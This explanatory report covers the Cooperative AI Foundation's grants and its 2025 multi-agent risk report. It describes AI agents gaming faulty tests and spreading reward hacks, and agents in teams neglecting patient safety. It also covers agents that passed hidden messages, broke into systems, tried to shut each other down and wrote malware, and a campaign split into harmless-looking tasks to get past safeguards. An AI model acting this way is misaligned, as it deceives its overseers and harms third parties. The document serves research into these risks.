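The foundation also runs a summer school, which grew from 46 people in 2024 to over 65 in 2025, according to CAIF's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025). In 2024 the foundation gave £54,544 to MATS and £14,533 to PIBBSS, two programmes that train new AI safety researchers. *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (Tilli and Eddington, 2025) describes some of the resulting projects, including one that developed a way to measure how much power an AI agent has over its environment.

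### The $10 million call

In June 2026 CAIF announced its largest funding programme so far, in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026). Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic funder and ARIA is a British government agency that funds research. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is supporting the call. Researchers could apply for up to $300,000 in the first tier or up to $1 million in the second, in four areas:

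- **Sandboxes and testbeds:** realistic environments for testing agents, such as virtual marketplaces.
- **The science of agent networks:** how large groups of agents gain abilities, become unstable or fail.
- **Agent infrastructure:** stress-testing the systems that agents use to prove their identity, build reputations and make commitments.
- **Oversight and control:** ways to monitor large numbers of agents and limit the harm they do together.

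Applications closed on 9 August, and CAIF expected to announce the winners in autumn. Its homepage had no announcement as of 9 September.

The call is worth up to $10 million, while CAIF spent about $5.7 million from its start to the end of 2024. In 2024 it struggled to find enough good proposals for a much smaller budget. Its prospects are better this time because its scope is clearer, its partners are better known and AI agents are far more common. But if the proposals are as weak as in 2024, CAIF and its partners will have to lower their standards or leave much of the money unspent.

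Google DeepMind's role also renews the concern about company influence. Two CAIF trustees work there, and Google sells the kind of agents that this research will examine. But the four areas don't appear lenient toward the industry, since a watchdog would also fund stress-testing and oversight. How far the call goes in that direction will depend on which projects win.

### How much difference has it made?

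CAIF's own reports mostly contain activity counts and survey results. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, Tilli (2025) says 74% of those at the 2024 summer school felt more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. Most participants in a retreat for senior researchers said it had led to new collaborations. These are good signs, but people who attend such events are already interested, and those who feel motivated may not go on to take a job in the field. CAIF could learn more by checking what attendees are doing two years later.

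Tilli, who runs CAIF's grants, says that its work typically takes years to have a measurable effect and that many of the funded projects hadn't finished. That was reasonable in March 2025, but it's less convincing now because 12 of the 17 listed grants were due to end by December 2025. CAIF should be able to say what most of them achieved.

Some outside evidence suggests that the research is good. Leading conferences accepted the Concordia and *CoopEval* papers after peer review. Other researchers have also started to use the work. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) re-examined GovSim using its public code, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) builds on GovSim and cites *CoopEval*. These papers show that the work has influenced other researchers, but not that it has influenced the companies that build agents.

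It's also hard to know how much of this would have happened without CAIF, which is the subject of its own neglectedness test. GovSim existed before its grant, and *CoopEval* had several funders. FOCAL received $500,000 from CAIF, but CAIF's main donor separately committed six times as much to the same laboratory. The clearest case of CAIF making a difference is one of its smaller early grants, which let FLAIR hire its first postdoctoral researcher, Schroeder de Witt, who later helped write CAIF's 2025 report on multi-agent risks.

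## What does "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" argue, and how has it held up?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that making every AI agent faithful to its principal won't prevent harm once many agents interact. Principals may want incompatible things, and small errors can grow as they pass between agents. CAIF published the report in February 2025, with 44 authors led by CAIF's Lewis Hammond.

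Later research mostly supports that conclusion, but in several experiments the trouble came less from conflicting interests than from agents copying each other's misconduct or leaving problems for someone else.

### Why aligning each agent isn't enough

The argument starts with a forecast that companies will deploy many agents, which will increasingly interact with one another. Groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare when the report came out, but that has changed. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) notes that coding tools now come with teams of agents that share a task list and message each other.

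Two further claims are matters of logic. Faithful agents can still conflict if their principals' interests clash, like the two agents in the payoff table who both defect. Agents can also fail when they want exactly the same thing. Suppose two cars are heading towards each other and both drivers only want to avoid a crash. If one swerves to its left and the other to its right, they still collide.

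The claim about errors is partly arithmetic. If 100 agents pass on a message in turn and each keeps 99% of it intact, only about 37% survives (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). But that assumes no agent corrects a mistake, and only experiments can show whether real agents correct mistakes or add to them.

Whether a group of AI agents can do things that none of its members can is also an empirical question. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jones and colleagues, who combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that doesn't. On a task to generate vulnerable code, the two models together succeeded 43% of the time, while each alone succeeded less than 3% of the time.

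We can show by logic alone that aligned agents can cause harm together, but not how often they will, how bad it will be, or whether more capable agents would solve the problem themselves. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination between agents with the same goal to fade as agents get better at communicating, but they think conflict and collusion could get worse, because greater ability doesn't remove the incentives behind them.

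### Three ways for a group to fail

The report sorts failures by two questions: do we want the agents to cooperate, and do they share a goal?

| | Agents share a goal | Agents' goals differ |
|---|---|---|
| **We want cooperation** | Miscoordination | Conflict |
| **We don't want cooperation** | Collusion | Collusion |

To illustrate miscoordination, the authors trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A vision model described a two-lane road with an ambulance coming up behind, and each copy chose a move without consulting the other. The two copies blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for ordinary copies of GPT-3.5.

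The authors call this a simple experiment that may not reflect real driving. The result was also almost inevitable because they had trained the two models to disagree and given them no way to communicate. The experiment illustrates the concept well but provides little evidence of how large the risk is.

The report uses "conflict" for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting where someone could be better off without making anyone else worse off, which includes overfishing as well as war. Its military example is a 2024 simulation by Rivera and colleagues, in which language models ran eight countries. All five models tested escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available. The simulation was a game, though, so it is weak evidence about how military software would behave.

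The collusion case comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using price-setting software in 2017. By the report's account, a 2020 study by Assad and colleagues found that this raised margins by 9% in markets with competing stations and by 28% in markets with only two stations. Hammond and colleagues say this strongly suggests that the algorithms learned to collude.

Higher margins alone wouldn't establish collusion, because software that predicts demand better could also raise them. But the pattern fits collusion, since two sellers can follow each other's prices more easily than ten can. The pattern also suggests that this failure doesn't require advanced AI, because most pricing software is much simpler than today's leading models.

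### Seven conditions that make failure likelier

The report calls the conditions that can lead to these failures "risk factors":

- **Information asymmetries:** one agent knows something another doesn't, which can lead to deception or a failed deal.
- **Network effects:** a small change in some agents or their connections can alter the behaviour of the whole group.
- **Selection pressures:** training, or users' choices between agents, can reward traits such as aggression and deceit.
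- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that adapt to each other can enter runaway feedback loops.
- **Commitment and trust:** agents may be unable to make believable promises, or able to make believable threats.
- **Emergent agency:** a group can have goals or abilities that no member has.
- **Multi-agent security:** attackers can use many agents at once, or exploit the connections between them.

Hammond and colleagues say the list may be incomplete and that its items overlap. For instance, private information can start a conflict, a feedback loop can escalate it, and a lack of trust can stop the parties from ending it. Emergent agency had the least support in 2025. It is the only factor without a case study, and the authors call their discussion of it "quite speculative".

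Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) classify these risks differently in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They cite the seven factors but treat multi-agent risk as one of ten categories. They put malicious instructions that pass between agents in a separate category, along with other instructions hidden in the data that agents read. Hammond and colleagues discuss such attacks under both network effects and security.

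### How a network spreads trouble

An error that nobody would notice in isolation can set off network effects. To test this, Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as one for teenagers. After each rewrite, a new copy of GPT-3.5 used the latest text to answer the questions, and GPT-4 marked the answers.

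The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, equivalent to losing about 6% of the remaining facts per rewrite.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the article had become false, because the new version may have left the fact out. The same model also did all the rewriting. "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" excludes risks that a single AI system could cause in essentially the same way, so this experiment arguably falls outside the report's own scope.

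A malicious instruction spreads faster when each compromised agent can keep passing it to others. If each one passes it to one new agent per round, starting from a single agent, the number compromised doubles every round and exceeds a million after 20 rounds. The report cites a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues in which a single doctored image could spread at roughly this pace through a network of up to a million agents.

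Agents that resemble each other can also make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents check a document and each misses 10% of the errors. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a given error only 0.1% of the time. If they are copies of one model and miss the same errors, the figure is 10%. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of models to power many agents, so they suggest using more varied models and releasing updates gradually.

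Some later evidence suggests that variety helps. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents left shared capacity unused. Giving each agent a different number in its prompt, rather than the same one, reduced the loss. But similarity can help too. In the driving experiment, the ordinary copies of GPT-3.5 probably kept out of the ambulance's way because they had the same habits.

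### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested network effects using much newer models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. It could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code to trick the test.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Catching the cheats offered limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

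Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Cheating occurred in 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour, compared with 2% of the rest. In networks where honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

This is good evidence for treating network effects as a risk factor, but it fits the three failure modes badly. The agents copied what they saw, partly because it seemed permitted and perhaps partly because it showed them how to pass. They didn't get in each other's way, fight or make a secret deal. Hammond and colleagues allow for failures that come from agents' weaknesses rather than their goals, but don't give these a separate failure mode.

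One result also supports working on individual agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If other models behaved like that, this kind of cheating might not spread. But it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

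### Problems that nobody owns

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

Those goals were incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The cheapest way to meet the safety goal therefore cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient.

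Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's software than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But on a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

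The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, notice the harm and try to fix it. Across the models, accounting for these behaviours cut the single agent's advantage from 24 points to 4. This explanation fit the news task less well. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels.

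The remedies are separate evidence for it. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving the team a written safety specification was the most reliable way to close the gap. Group chats and having agents review each other's work weren't reliable.

Hammond and colleagues mention this problem under ethics, where they mostly discuss how to divide blame. The sepsis results suggest that it belongs among the risk factors, because it can itself cause harm. The results also weaken the prediction that failures among agents with a shared goal will fade as models improve.

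### When each agent has its own user

The agents in those two studies weren't working for rival principals, so neither study tests the part of the argument about conflicting interests. Paliskara and colleagues came closer by giving each agent its own user. In one setting, agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, while a single agent acting for everyone achieved 64%. Teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7%.

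Conflicting interests were only part of the problem. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In a clinic-scheduling task, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. So separate agents did worse by default, as one would expect from the 2025 report, but better team design closed some of the gap without changing what any user wanted.

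### Have the warnings come true?

CAIF thinks some of the risks the report warned about have since occurred. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) writes that "none of this was unanticipated" and cites the 2025 report. Anderson is CAIF's research strategist, so this isn't an independent verdict, but two of the incidents fit the report's warnings well.

In the first, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. This got past safeguards that judged each task on its own. The method closely resembles the 2024 experiment in which two models together produced code that neither could reliably produce alone.

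In the second, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. They used file names to create a hidden message board, shared ways to break in, and called themselves a "swarm". One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. The report's chapter on emergent agency lacked this sort of case.

It's less clear that the group corrupted its members. Anderson says the agents probably wouldn't have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off monitoring for these tests and used models with weaker refusals. Anderson cites Anthropic's finding that groups of agents discover about as many software flaws as individual agents given the same amount of computation, so a group isn't always more dangerous than its members.

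Anderson also describes an experiment that fits the report's idea of conflict. Anthropic gave several Claude agents a shared codebase and told them to convert it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware.

### From the report to policy

CAIF's claim to have added risks to the EU's code of practice refers only to drafts of the code. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, and the final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of the most advanced models, not to AI systems. The chapter would therefore not cover a company that connects hundreds of agents built on someone else's model.

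CAIF has since set out a broader programme in a memo based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The workshop brought together 40 experts, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) lists five areas for action:

- **Identify:** give agents standard IDs so that investigators can trace who is responsible for them.
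- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave when they interact.
- **Monitor:** watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically.
- **Report:** share information about incidents before they spread.
- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward good behaviour.

Most of these ideas already appear in the 2025 report, so the memo is more useful as a checklist for governments than as new analysis. Its emphasis on accountability fits the later findings about diffusion of responsibility.

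CAIF had already asked for multi-agent testing in September 2024, in *Cooperative AI and Governance*. Companies have been slow to respond, at least in public. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples of such testing in the safety documents that developers publish with their models: some basic tests for Claude Opus 5, and a simulated business contest called Vending Bench Arena.
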